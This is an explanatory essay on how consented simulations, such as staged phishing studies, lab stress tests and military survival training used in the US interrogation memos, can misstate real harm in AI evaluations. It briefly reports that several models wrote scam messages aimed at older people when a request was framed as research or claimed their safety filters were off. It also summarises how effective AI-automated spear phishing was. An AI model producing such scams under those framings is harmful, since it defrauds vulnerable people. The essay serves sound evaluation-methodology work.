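# When Consented Simulations of Harm Fail as Evidence About Real Harm in AI Evaluations

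## What consented simulations of harm are and what they are used to show

A consented simulation of harm is a test in which researchers stage a harmful act, such as a scam or an attempt at manipulation, on people who agreed to take part or on fictional victims. AI companies and academic researchers run these tests to find out how much damage an AI system could do without causing real harm. It is difficult to know how closely the reactions of these stand-ins match those of real victims.

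For example, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people on US university campuses through flyers and university mailing lists, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails but sent them phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into opening a harmful link or giving away private information. One group got a generic scam email and a second got an email written by human experts. A third got emails from an AI tool that had first searched the web for facts about each recipient, and a fourth got the tool's emails after a person had checked them. The click rate, the share of recipients who pressed the link, was 12% for the generic email, 54% for the experts' email, 54% for the fully automated emails and 56% for the checked ones. The link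 opened a survey about the study. Nobody lost any money, and the researchers explained everything afterwards.

Suppose a biology student in the third group clicked the link. Her click is fair evidence that the email was convincing enough to act on. It does not show whether she would have entered her password on the next page, whether her bank would have stopped the payment, or how losing the money would have affected her. It also does not show whether she would have clicked in a week when she was not expecting emails from a study.

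### Why researchers use stand-ins

Researchers cannot settle those questions by letting the scam run its course. The main US statement of the rule against doing so is *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission issued in 1979. The commission had in mind abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, whose researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men to watch the disease progress. It set out two duties of beneficence: do not harm, and maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. It also said that participants should be told, before they agree, that they may withdraw at any time.

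The commission still allowed some risk. It accepted that "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful", and it left room for studies with a significant risk of serious impairment if reviewers insist on an extraordinary justification. Reviewers would usually look for that justification in a likely benefit to the participant. Unlike a trial of a cancer drug, a staged fraud that really emptied a volunteer's savings account could not offer such a benefit.

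The Belmont principles let a researcher withhold part of the truth from participants only if the study cannot work otherwise, the hidden part carries no more than minimal risk, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing. Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what was staged and correcting any false beliefs it gave them. The current regulation, *Protection of Human Subjects* in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Universities apply these limits in their own rules, such as William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, which restricts deception to minimal-risk procedures. Researchers can therefore deceive participants or expose them to serious danger, but they can hardly ever do both in the same study, whereas a real fraud always does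 both.

Phishing researchers noticed the problem long before language models could write phishing emails. *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* (Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, 2006) described ethics and accuracy as conflicting requirements, because measures that protect participants may also change how they perceive the attack.

### Five designs

Five designs recur in this field. They differ in what the person on the receiving end knows and in who can call a halt.

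In role-play, a tester pretends to be a victim. She might write to a chatbot as a lonely teenager or a pensioner worried about his bank account. She knows that the conversation is a test and that she won't suffer her character's losses, and she can stop at any time. Much red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make an AI system behave harmfully, works this way.

In informed participation, people respond as themselves and know what the study is about. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked US working adults for their name, workplace, job title, a coworker's first name and a short description of a shared project, which were used to personalise phishing messages. The consent page had already told them that the messages would be fictional and AI-generated. Each respondent then chose whether to open the link, investigate further, delete the message or report it. Anyone could leave without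 penalty.

Authorised deception is a design in which participants agree to a study but learn its true purpose only afterwards. The campus test is an example, because the volunteers knew that emails would come but not that the emails were phishing or that the researchers were tracking the link. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used a milder version, in which participants agreed to rate the quality and suspiciousness of some emails without being told that the study was about AI-generated phishing. US law uses the term more strictly. According to *Exemptions 45 CFR 46 104*, from the US Army's medical research command (MRDC), a deceptive study can use one exemption from the regulation only if participants agree beforehand to being unaware or misled. In either version participants keep the right to withdraw, but they will not use it during an event they do not recognise as part of the study,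 so only the researcher can stop the event.

A field experiment takes place in people's ordinary setting, and they do not know at the time that a given event is part of it. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz ran one on users of a popular auction site. They sent messages that looked like phishing, used a design that let them detect a recipient's login without seeing the password, and measured a success rate of about 11%. Recipients can ignore such a message, but they cannot withdraw from a study they have never heard of, so only the researchers and whoever oversees them can stop it. A field experiment to which nobody consented is not a consented simulation, and it is useful here mainly as a standard of comparison. *To Deceive or not to Deceive*, a paper on the ethics of phishing research, describes field experiments as the most realistic way to study phishing and also the most complicated ethically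 and legally.

Synthetic victims are targets that researchers invent for a test, either fictional people in a prompt or simulated users, which are language models instructed to play the human side of a conversation. Heiding and colleagues had five models write 250 phishing emails to invented people, and used the emails to test how well AI systems detect phishing. No real person is targeted, so there is no one to inform or who might want to stop. The US regulation defines a human subject as a "living individual", so its consent rules do not protect a synthetic victim, and a researcher can make the staged act as cruel as she likes. But an invented person cannot be deceived, and another model can only predict whether such a person would be.

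### Three kinds of validity

Methodologists separate several ways in which a well-run test can still mislead, and three of them matter here.

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 senior volunteers and reported that 12 of them, or 11%, were "compromised". Those 12 had clicked a link and landed on a page explaining the study. No money or banking information changed hands, as Carrier Management (2025) noted. The 11% is therefore a click rate, although "compromised" suggests something worse. The absence of a click is also ambiguous, because some volunteers who appeared to resist may never have opened the email. In an earlier version of the campus study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing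 Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) reported that only 60 of the 101 volunteers showed any activity after signing up, counting either a click or a claim for the gift card within a week.

External validity is whether a result holds for people, settings and times other than those tested. In the campus study, everyone who was sent the experts' email received the same invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, which suited them because they were all students or researchers. Heiding and colleagues expect that the same email would probably fail in a company or among the general public, so its 54% result cannot be assumed to hold for either.

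A test has ecological validity if it resembles the real situation in the ways that affect the result. Respondents in *Engineered Persuasion* read a message in a survey that has already mentioned phishing and then choose from a list of answers, whereas an employee would see the same message between two meetings and have no list. Deceiving participants does not fully solve this problem. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* points out that a laboratory differs from normal work even when participants are unaware of the researchers' aims. The campus emails were more realistic because they reached people's own inboxes through ordinary spam filters. No criminal was behind the link, but recipients could not see that, so it should have had little effect on whether they clicked.

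### Harm as a chain of quantities

It helps to write the expected harm from some act of an AI system as a product:

harm = people exposed × probability that the model performs the act × probability that the target succumbs × severity for that target

In the phishing case, the people exposed are those someone asks the model to target. The second quantity is how often the model complies, the third is how often a target is deceived, and the fourth, severity, is how much harm the deceived target suffers, financial or otherwise. Most tests measure only one of these quantities, and the rest are assumed.

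The table uses invented round numbers to show how a loss estimate can depend on guesses. A hypothetical test establishes, without error, that 10% of targets succumb. Combining that rate with guesses for the other quantities gives an estimated loss of $1 million. The two rows below the estimate keep the measured 10% and change only the model's compliance and the severity.

| Invented case | People exposed | Model performs the act | Target succumbs (measured) | Loss per victim | Total loss |
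|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' estimate | 1,000,000 | 10% | 10% | $100 | $1,000,000 |
| Model usually refuses, banks refund most losses | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% | $20 | $20,000 |
| Attackers rephrase until the model complies, victims lose savings | 1,000,000 | 50% | 10% | $2,000 | $100,000,000 |

In the second row the estimate is 50 times too high, and in the third it is 100 times too low. A larger sample of volunteers would not have reduced these errors, because the measured quantity was already correct.

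Multiplying averages can give the wrong total even when every average is correct. In another invented example, 900 people are deceived 1% of the time and would each lose $100, while 100 people are deceived half the time and would each lose $10,000. The average person is deceived 5.9% of the time and would lose $1,090, which gives a total of about $64,000 for all 1,000 people. Calculating the two groups' losses separately and adding them gives about $501,000, nearly eight times as much, because the people who are easiest to deceive also have the most to lose. Expected losses therefore have to be calculated for each person, or at least each group, before they are added up, and a study that reports only a single click rate doesn't provide enough data to do this.

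Heiding and colleagues built a real chain of this kind from the criminal's point of view. They calculated the expected revenue from one target as *m* × *p* × *q*, where *m* is the money from a successful attack, *p* is the probability of a click and *q* is the probability that a click turns into revenue. Their experiment measured *p*. For *m* they used an industry estimate of $136 and assumed that the amount is unrelated to the chance of success, an assumption that fails in the example of the 1,000 people. They found no credible figure for *q*, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% depending on the industry. At US wages and with the same click rate, the fully automated emails lose the criminal $11 an hour at the lowest value of *q* and earn $310 an hour at the highest.

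### What a model will do, what people will do, what people will suffer

Researchers use these tests to support three different claims, and the evidence needed for each is different.

Testing a claim about what a model will do requires no human victim. Heiding and Lermen gave each of six models 40 requests for scam messages aimed at older people. Some requests were plain, while others were presented as academic research or told the model that its safety filters were off. Four models complied at least 70% of the time with one or more of these approaches; Claude and GPT-5 complied least often. A fictional target is sufficient for this kind of test if the model treats the request as it would treat a criminal's. Many safety evaluations test only the model. De Miguel Velázquez (2025) observes in *Beyond Templates* that risks from the interaction between people and AI account for most real-world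 AI harms but remain underrepresented in such evaluations.

How people will respond has to be tested on people, and consented tests of this kind give their best evidence when they compare groups. In the campus study, volunteers were randomly assigned to different emails. Any effect of signing up on their wariness was the same across groups, so the gap between 12% and 54% is sound evidence that the personalised AI emails worked better on that population than the generic one. The 54% rate itself is a weaker finding. Heiding and Lermen suspect that their own volunteers were more careful than real targets, because they knew of a study on emails and received several within days. The campus volunteers might instead have been less careful, because they had been told to expect marketing emails. The same distinction between rates and comparisons applies to Google DeepMind's experiments on AI manipulation,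 which also used consenting participants.

None of the tests described so far can support the third claim, about what people will suffer, because their designers took care that nobody would suffer anything. Estimates of severity have to come from elsewhere, and the available figures differ widely. The campus study's figure is $136 per successful attack. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI data in which some 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, or about $33,000 each, which is over 200 times as much. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since the FBI's covers every sort of online fraud and people who lose a small sum probably complain less often. But an analyst who wants to turn a click rate into an amount of harm has to choose a figure in that range, and the click rate doesn't help her choose. One of the 12 seniors who clicked, a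 retired physician of 85, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently nearly lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

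## How consent, control, uncertainty and support change a harm

The phishing tests did not measure severity because nobody in them lost anything. A researcher could try to measure it by having volunteers agree to an event that is physically identical to the real harm, with the same electric shocks or the same nights without sleep. The volunteers' distress would be genuine, but it might not match what a victim would feel. Consent changes the moral character of the act, which is a matter for philosophy. The conditions that usually come with consent may also change how much the act hurts, which has to be tested by experiment.

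### Wrong and harm

Consent changes what other people may do. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, gives the example of a mug. The owner's rights forbid anyone else to take it, but once she gives permission, a borrower does not wrong her. Hurd (2009), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, describes a power to remove long-standing barriers to others' actions with a nod. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, quotes Hurd's well-known line that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake".

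Consent can make an act permissible without making it less harmful. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026) describes a patient with a disabling illness who chooses an experimental operation that might cure her or kill her. The surgeon who operates seems to do nothing wrong, but if she dies, she loses exactly what she would have lost had he operated without asking. An act can also wrong someone without harming her, as when a person takes her mug without permission and returns it, washed, before she notices.

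As with the surgery, consent to a simulation removes the wrong but leaves the physical event. Its effect on the resulting harm depends on the kind of harm. In an abstract that LexBlog (2026) reprints, Simons writes that intentional torts, which are civil wrongs such as battery and false imprisonment, cause physical harm, emotional harm or dignitary offence, and that consent "vitiates the wrong". A bruise is the same with or without consent. Dignitary offence, the insult of being handled against one's will, mostly goes away because the volunteer was willing. The effect on emotional harm is less clear. Part of a fraud victim's distress may come from the thought that somebody set out to cheat her, and a volunteer who knows the fraud is staged has no reason to think so.

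That last effect depends on what the person believes at the time, whereas the moral effect depends on what she agreed to. Under authorised deception, a person can consent to a simulation and still believe it is real when it happens. A volunteer in the campus phishing study had agreed to take part, but if she realised she had clicked a phishing link, she could feel the same alarm as a real victim until she read the researchers' explanation. An office worker might make the opposite mistake and take a genuine fraud for one of her employer's drills. The fraudster wrongs her, but she feels nothing until the money is gone. To predict how upset someone will be, a researcher therefore needs to know whether the target thought the event was real, which a signed consent form doesn't show.

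Poor consent doesn't necessarily spoil the evidence either. Philosophers disagree about how informed, free and competent a person must be for her consent to count, as Dougherty (2021) explains in *Consent*. The campus volunteers had agreed to receive marketing emails, which may not have covered phishing. That matters to an ethics board, but it has little bearing on whether the volunteers' clicks resembled those of real targets. If anything, a vaguer consent form makes their behavior more natural.

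However realistic its staging, a consented test cannot reproduce the wrong of doing something to people without their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists the main arguments for requiring consent in medicine and research. The simplest is protecting people's health and welfare, and the others include autonomy, trust, self-ownership and non-domination. A fraud victim whose bank refunds every dollar may still have a complaint on several of these grounds. Anyone who counts such complaints as part of the harm has to add them to the estimate by argument, because asking for consent removes them from the test.

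### Control

A consenting participant may suffer less than an unwilling one from the same physical event, because she can usually stop it, knows roughly how bad it can get, and has people nearby who will help her if it goes badly. Psychologists have studied each of these advantages in the laboratory, though seldom with consent in mind.

In classic experiments on control around 1970, the psychologist Jay Weiss wired rats together so that they received the same tail shocks at the same moments. One rat could avoid or end the shock, in some versions by turning a wheel. Its "yoked" partner had a wheel that did nothing. The yoked rats developed more severe stomach ulcers. The design closely parallels the problem with consented simulations, because two subjects go through the same physical event but only one can do anything about it.

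The evidence from stress hormones is less consistent. The introduction to *The Relationship Between Perceived Control and Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal Axis Reactivity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments that measured cortisol and related stress hormones. Dogs had a larger hormonal response to shocks they could not control than to shocks they could. Sheep that could predict an unpleasant event but not control it had more cortisol than a comparison group. Other researchers varied control in rodents and found no difference.

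Results in people also conflict. Liu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 208 laboratory studies in which demanding performance tasks raised cortisol if participants could not control the outcome. They also cite experiments that varied control directly and found no effect, one with a simulated driving task and another with people who had specific phobias. They suggest that researchers changed how much control people actually had, while the body responds to how much control people feel they have. That feeling can differ widely between two people in the same situation.

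To test the idea, the researchers put 54 students in Beijing through the same version of the Trier Social Stress Test. Each student had five minutes to prepare a speech, then spent five minutes answering an accusation of stealing in front of three experimenters posing as supermarket managers. The student then counted down from 1,022 in steps of 13 for five minutes, restarting after every mistake. The researchers collected saliva once before the test and four times afterwards to measure cortisol. Immediately after the test, the students rated how much control they had felt on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 53 and ranged from 19 to 100. Students who felt less control tended to have larger cortisol responses (a correlation of −0.41), and the ratings accounted for about 17% of the variation in cortisol response between students.

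This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the study did not vary the students' sense of control. They rated their control after the test, when a student whose heart was still pounding might well have decided that she had not been in control. Students who reported more control also tended to have more cortisol before the test began. The researchers measured each response as a rise from that starting point, so some of those students' levels may have had less room to rise. All 54 students had consented to the experiment, so the study compares volunteers who felt more and less in control of a speech, which is a much narrower contrast than that between a volunteer and a victim.

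### Uncertainty

An experiment with electric shocks avoided most of these problems by varying control and uncertainty separately. For *Alcohol's effects during uncertain and uncontrollable stressors in the laboratory*, Bradford, Shireman and colleagues recruited 128 social drinkers aged 21 to 35. Half drank alcohol first, and the rest had none, although 32 of these believed they had. Each person then received a series of shocks to the fingers, each lasting a fifth of a second and none stronger than the maximum they had earlier said they could tolerate.

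A square appeared on a screen six seconds before each shock. In the "certain" blocks, it showed a number that told the participant how strong the shock would be. In the "uncertain" blocks, it showed a question mark, and the participant knew only a range, such as 4 to 8. In half of the blocks of each kind, participants falsely believed that they could lower the intensity by two levels by pulling a trigger. Every combination delivered six shocks with the same average intensity, 60% of the person's own maximum, so shock strength could not explain differences in distress.

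Participants who had drunk no alcohol reported about half a point more anxiety on a five-point scale when the shock's intensity was uncertain, and 0.7 points more when they believed they had no control. The researchers also measured how hard people blinked at a sudden loud noise, a reflex that grows stronger under threat. Uncertainty strengthened the reflex, as expected. The researchers expected control to weaken it, but people startled more when they thought they could lower the shock. Bradford and colleagues suggest that a controllable block first presented a higher possible intensity, and that the reflex responded to that before the feeling of control could calm it. Neither uncertainty nor control had a clear effect on a third measure, a brain response that tracks attention.

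The study mainly examined the effects of alcohol. Alcohol reduced anxiety and startle overall, and reduced them more when the shocks were uncertain than when they were certain. The researchers found no such difference between shocks that people thought they could control and shocks that they thought they could not. This result concerns which kind of stress alcohol relieves best, so it does not show that control is unimportant. Sober participants still reported more anxiety without control, which is the comparison relevant to consented simulations.

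The trigger in this design was fake, and that detail carries over to tests of AI systems. Participants felt less anxious because they believed they had some control, even though they had none. Similarly, a volunteer who never uses her right to withdraw may still benefit from knowing about it, so the fact that nobody left does not show that the right was irrelevant. Authorised deception weakens this benefit, because participants do not recognise the event as part of the study.

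The uncertainty in the experiment was also small. Participants did not know whether the next shock would be a 4 or an 8, but they knew that it would last an instant and would not exceed a limit they had chosen. Someone who has just typed her bank password into a fake website doesn't know of any such limit on the harm. Distress may well grow as the limits disappear, but the experiment did not test this, and no ethics board would allow it to. Weiss's rats are closer to her situation because they had not consented to the shocks or chosen a maximum. He found that rats that heard a warning tone before each shock developed fewer ulcers than rats that received the same shocks without one.

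### Support

There is similar evidence on how company affects stress. In 1995 Clemens Kirschbaum, one of the developers of the Trier test, and his colleagues gave it to 66 men and women who had prepared for it alone, with a stranger of the opposite sex or with their partner. Men who prepared with their partner released less cortisol, while women who did so tended to release more. In 2003 Markus Heinrichs and colleagues gave the test to 37 men and found a smaller cortisol response in those whose best friend had helped them prepare.

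Support can make an event less stressful, but its effect depends on who gives it and who receives it. Consented studies nearly always include some support, even if it is only a researcher in the next room and a debriefing at the end. Some real victims have support too. The retired physician in the phishing study had a bank that declined the payment, which probably helped him more than a friend's sympathy could have.

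These experiments make it likely that volunteers often suffer less than victims would from the same event, at least by their own account, but they do not show how much less. Nobody can calculate the ratio between captives' and volunteers' rates of lasting psychological damage from a difference of 0.7 points on an anxiety scale after shocks lasting a fifth of a second. Lawyers at the US Justice Department needed that ratio in 2002, and in effect they assumed it was close to one.

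### Survival training as evidence about interrogation

The US military runs a course called Survival, Evasion, Resistance and Escape (SERE) for personnel at high risk of capture. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2008), its resistance phase exposes them to physical and psychological pressures that imitate what they might face from an enemy who ignores the Geneva Conventions. *Testosterone status following short‐term, severe energy deficit*, a study of US Marines, describes ten days of classroom teaching followed by two and a half days each of survival skills, evading pursuit and, finally, simulated captivity.

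After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA wanted to use techniques from this course on captured members of al-Qaeda. US law counts severe mental suffering as torture only if it involves "prolonged mental harm", which the Justice Department's lawyers took to mean harm lasting months or years. The CIA's lawyers therefore needed a prediction of the techniques' long-term effects. They asked the department's Office of Legal Counsel about ten techniques for use on a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah, including sleep deprivation, confinement in a box, and the waterboard, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on the prisoner's face to make him feel he is drowning.

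The Office of Legal Counsel's reply, *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), relied heavily on SERE records that the CIA had supplied. Jay Bybee, the head of the office, signed it on 1 August 2002. Of 26,829 students who went through the Air Force course from 1992 to 2001, 4.3% had contact with psychological services. Of those, 3.2% were removed from the course for psychological reasons, which is about 37 people, or 0.14% of all students. Another official had trained 10,000 students, only two of whom dropped out after the techniques were used on them. Bybee concluded that the continued use of the methods on trainees without mental health consequences made such consequences "highly improbable" for Zubaydah.

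The figures have serious gaps even as evidence about the trainees. The Air Force did not survey people who had finished the course. The official who supplied the numbers based his confidence that there was no long-term damage on the debriefing straight after training and on how few people had complained. He knew of one letter about long-term effects, from someone who had trained more than 20 years earlier, and he thought it impossible to link that person's symptoms to the course. He had no experience of the waterboard, so his figures seem not to cover the technique that posed the hardest legal question. For the waterboard, Bybee relied on reports from people familiar with Navy training, who said they had seen no significant long-term problems.

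Bybee's own legal reasoning also contained the main objection to his inference. He accepted that the waterboard counted as a threat of imminent death because, although medical staff would be present to keep Zubaydah safe, Zubaydah would not know about the precautions and would feel that he was drowning. But when Bybee assessed lasting harm, he relied on soldiers for whom the waterboard was an exercise, and he did not ask whether believing the threat might affect the outcome.

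The CIA's assessment described Zubaydah as "remarkably resilient" and said he had a durable support system of faith, the blessings of religious leaders and the camaraderie of fellow fighters. Under the interrogation plan, however, he would have contact only with a new interrogator and a SERE psychologist, so he could keep his faith but would not have the company of other fighters.

Steven Bradbury, a later official in the same office, reconsidered the question in May 2005 and was franker about the comparison. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A to Certain Techniques* (2005), which he signed, he wrote that trainees "know it is part of a training program, not a real-life interrogation regime". He added that they presumably also know it will last only a short time and presumably have assurances that it will not significantly harm them. He warned against "undue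 reliance" on their experience. In a footnote he reported a harsher judgement from the CIA's own medical office, as recorded by the CIA's inspector general, that the trainers' waterboard experience differed so much from the agency's later practice that it was "almost irrelevant".

Bradbury nevertheless said the training had some value as evidence, and he used it. He wrote that, as far as the CIA knew, none of the thousands of people waterboarded in training had suffered prolonged mental harm. An expert on treating torture victims had recently told a Senate committee that some US personnel spoke of needing 15 years of therapy after such training. Bradbury mentioned this testimony and answered that the CIA had asked the Defense Department in 2002 and learned of nothing to support such statements. But a department that does not follow up its trainees would not necessarily hear about such cases.

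Bradbury took the same approach to sleep deprivation. In the longest studies, volunteers had stayed awake for 8 to 11 days with few physical problems, and the CIA's limit was seven and a half days. He acknowledged that the volunteers had been free to move about, had plenty of time to relax and often ate more than usual, while a prisoner would be in shackles, usually standing, and possibly on a reduced diet. He still concluded that the technique would not cause severe physical pain, partly because the CIA's medical staff had told him so and partly because of the volunteers' experience. Twenty days later he signed another opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of United States Obligations Under Article 16* (2005), which applied a different legal standard. In it he conceded "obvious differences between training exercises and actual interrogations" but again counted the use of similar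 techniques on American troops in the programme's favour.

After the Obama administration released the memos in April 2009, journalists asked scientists who had studied SERE trainees what they thought. Several called the comparison "scientifically inappropriate", according to *Psychologists Dispute Claim In Interrogation Memos*, a National Public Radio story carried by KPBS. Only Gary Hazlett, who had studied stress in these courses for years, spoke on the record. He said that the soldiers keep a good deal of control because they can refuse and end the exercise whenever they like, while detainees cannot. The story added that dozens of studies link a perceived lack of control during trauma to a higher risk of post-traumatic stress disorder and depression.

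Hazlett's point needs qualifying because the Marine study describes SERE as a requirement for personnel at high risk of capture. A soldier can quit, but doing so probably has consequences. The other differences remain, and one of them is not psychological.

| | SERE trainee | Detainee under the CIA's 2005 rules |
|---|---|---|
| What the person knows | It is training and will presumably end soon | The interrogation is real, and he may not know about the safeguards |
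| Who can stop it | The trainee, as well as the staff | CIA staff, including medical staff |
| Longest permitted waterboard exposure | Two applications of 40 seconds, or 80 seconds in all | 12 minutes a day on five days, or one hour in all |
| People who might help | Instructors, psychologists and fellow trainees | A physician and a psychologist working for the CIA |

At these limits, the detainee's exposure is 45 times the trainee's. Even if consent and control made no difference, the training could not show that the larger exposure was safe.

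### Strong stress in people who know it is training

The training provokes a strong physical response even though the trainees are safe and know that their captors are instructors. A 2014 study of people on the course, *The catecholamine neurotransmitter precursor tyrosine increases anger*, found that their heart rates during a second mock interrogation peaked at an average of 173.5 beats a minute, a rate more typical of hard running. Their cortisol was about five times as high as on a comparable evening in the classroom week, whereas the Trier test typically doubles or triples it.

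Some of the hormonal change may come from hunger. The Marines got roughly 300 calories a day during the field phases and captivity, after days of marching with heavy packs. Hunger doesn't explain the heart rates well, though, because the trainees were being questioned at the time and not exercising.

A large stress response also does not amount to harm. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* summarises a 2001 study by Morgan and colleagues of 44 soldiers on the course. Soldiers with larger cortisol responses tended to get higher scores from their instructors for performance under interrogation. Military trainers treat stress as something the course has to produce, and in *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?*, Wisén, Larsson and colleagues (2022) measured soldiers' cortisol to find out whether a similar course was stressful enough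 to be effective. A hormone reading taken on the day shows that the body has responded to stress, but not whether the person will have nightmares a year later, which is the question the memos depended on.

### What the training data could have supported

The SERE records are decent evidence for some claims. They show that very few Air Force students left the course for psychological reasons. The hormone studies show that mock captivity causes intense short-term stress in fit soldiers. Trainees' accounts of the waterboard support Bradbury's own claim that even people who know the technique well, and know they will not drown, experience the sensation of drowning. If knowing about the safeguards does not prevent that sensation, we should expect it in a prisoner who does not know about them.

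That last inference is sound because the known differences mostly make harm more likely for prisoners. A prisoner has less control than a trainee, less idea of when the ordeal will end, less support and a much larger dose. A bad reaction in trainees is therefore a warning about prisoners. The absence of one is much weaker evidence that prisoners would be unharmed, because any of those differences might have protected the trainees. The same reasoning applies to a test of a manipulative chatbot. If volunteers become distressed even though they know they can leave, the developer has good reason to worry about ordinary users. If they stay calm, she has learned little about how the chatbot would affect a lonely user who mistakes the conversation for a real friendship.

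The argument only works if the researcher knows whether the differences make the simulation look better or worse than the real event, and this is not always obvious. In Bradford's experiment, the effect of control on startle was the opposite of what was expected. A tester who plays a victim may exaggerate her distress because she thinks this is her job. The real prisoner may be unusually tough, as the CIA believed Zubaydah was. Each of these could make the simulation look worse than the real event, in which case even a bad result would be an unreliable warning.

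The SERE data could support almost no conclusion about lasting harm, either way. If, hypothetically, 500 of the 26,829 Air Force students had developed serious symptoms in the year after they graduated, the share removed from the course would still be 0.14%. To learn about lasting harm, the Air Force would have had to examine former students months and years later and compare them with similar soldiers who had not taken the course. Even then, the result would have described trainees, and applying it to prisoners would have required evidence from people who had been through real captivity.

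Bradbury had a little evidence of that kind. By 2005 the CIA had waterboarded three detainees, and its medical office reported no sign of mental harm in any of them after more than 25 months. These men had not consented and could not stop the treatment, and two of them had received far more of it than any trainee, so their cases bore more directly on the legal question than those of thousands of soldiers. But there were only three, and the doctors who assessed them worked for the agency that had interrogated them.

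## Experiments on how knowing about a study changes behaviour

Phishing researchers can tell half of their participants what a study is about, or have some of them use their own bank accounts, and see whether the groups behave differently. They can do this because little is at stake when someone misjudges an email in a study. Survival instructors could not run their course on soldiers who believed the captors were real, so nobody could measure how much knowing the captors were not real protected the trainees.

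### Telling people what to look for

Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2015), in *The design of phishing studies*, asked 117 people to manage 50 emails, some phishing and some genuine, in a role play. The researchers told only half of them that the study was testing whether they could identify phishing emails. The informed half was significantly better at telling phishing from genuine emails. *Phishing for the Truth* (2013), an earlier paper on the experiment, also reported that informed participants took longer to decide.

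A person who knows she is in a phishing study could catch more phishing emails simply because she has become suspicious of everything, in which case she will also discard more genuine ones. Or she could examine each email more carefully and make fewer mistakes of both sorts. Signal detection theory, which Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016) applied to phishing in *Quantifying phishing susceptibility for detection and behavior decisions*, separates these explanations by counting hits and false alarms. A hit is a phishing email that the person identifies as phishing, and a false alarm is a genuine email that she takes for phishing. The theory combines the two rates into a measure of skill called d′:

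d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who guesses has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, so their d′ is 0. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented group | Hits (of 100 phishing emails) | False alarms (of 100 genuine emails) | Correct decisions (of 200) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
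| Not informed | 60 | 30 | 130 | 0.78 |
| Informed, and more suspicious of everything | 75 | 46 | 129 | 0.77 |
| Informed, and better at telling emails apart | 75 | 17 | 158 | 1.63 |

Both informed groups catch 75 phishing emails instead of 60. The suspicious group also raises 16 more false alarms, so it is no more accurate than the uninformed group. Parsons and colleagues found the pattern in the bottom row, where informed participants were better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones and had no general bias towards calling emails phishing.

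Informing participants raised their skill, so an informed group's d′ overstates how well people do when nobody has warned them, which is most of the time. If the information had only made participants more suspicious, d′ would still have measured their skill correctly. A phishing trial that sends no genuine emails and reports only a click rate cannot distinguish suspicion from skill.

In *Why do some people manage phishing e‐mails better than others?*, Pattinson, Jerram and colleagues (2012), the same research team, also reported that informed participants managed phishing emails better. They noted that their participants were university students and said they did not claim to measure actual susceptibility to phishing.

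Many researchers now hide the purpose of a study for this reason. In *Revealing the Hidden Effects of Phishing Emails* (2023), Abdrabou, Dietz and colleagues had 39 people play a personal assistant sorting the boss's 36 emails into folders. Nine were phishing emails, but the researchers did not ask anyone to look for phishing until the sorting was over. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), researchers worked with a company and did not tell its staff that they were in a study while the test emails were going out.

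### Giving people something to lose

Everyone in the experiment by Parsons and colleagues was playing a role, so a wrong decision had no consequences for them, and hiding the purpose does not change that. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested whether this lack of consequences matters.

The researchers recruited 67 customers of a single bank from around Harvard, paid them $25 each, and had each one do some online banking on a laptop, alone in a classroom. They asked 28 people to log in to their own accounts. Another 19 used a test account and played a doctor catching up on his banking on a Sunday afternoon. The remaining 20 played the same doctor but also read a paragraph saying that he wanted to protect his password.

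Software on the laptop then made the bank's site look less and less safe over three logins. At the first login, it removed the signs of an encrypted connection (HTTPS), such as the lock icon. At the second, it also put a maintenance notice in place of the picture that each customer had chosen as proof that the site was genuine. At the third, it replaced the password page with a full-page Internet Explorer 7 warning that recommended closing the site. The connection remained secure throughout. The researchers' rule was to deceive participants only by making them feel less safe than they were.

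| What participants saw | Entered password: own account | Entered password: playing a role | Own-account rate ÷ role-play rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of encryption | 27 of 27 (100%) | 36 of 36 (100%) | 1.00 |
| Chosen picture missing | 23 of 25 (92%) | 35 of 35 (100%) | 0.92 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 (36%) | 22 of 35 (63%) | 0.58 |

People playing the doctor were less careful with his password than other people were with their own. The artificial role made people look worse at protecting themselves, which is the opposite of the effect Parsons and colleagues found from informing participants.

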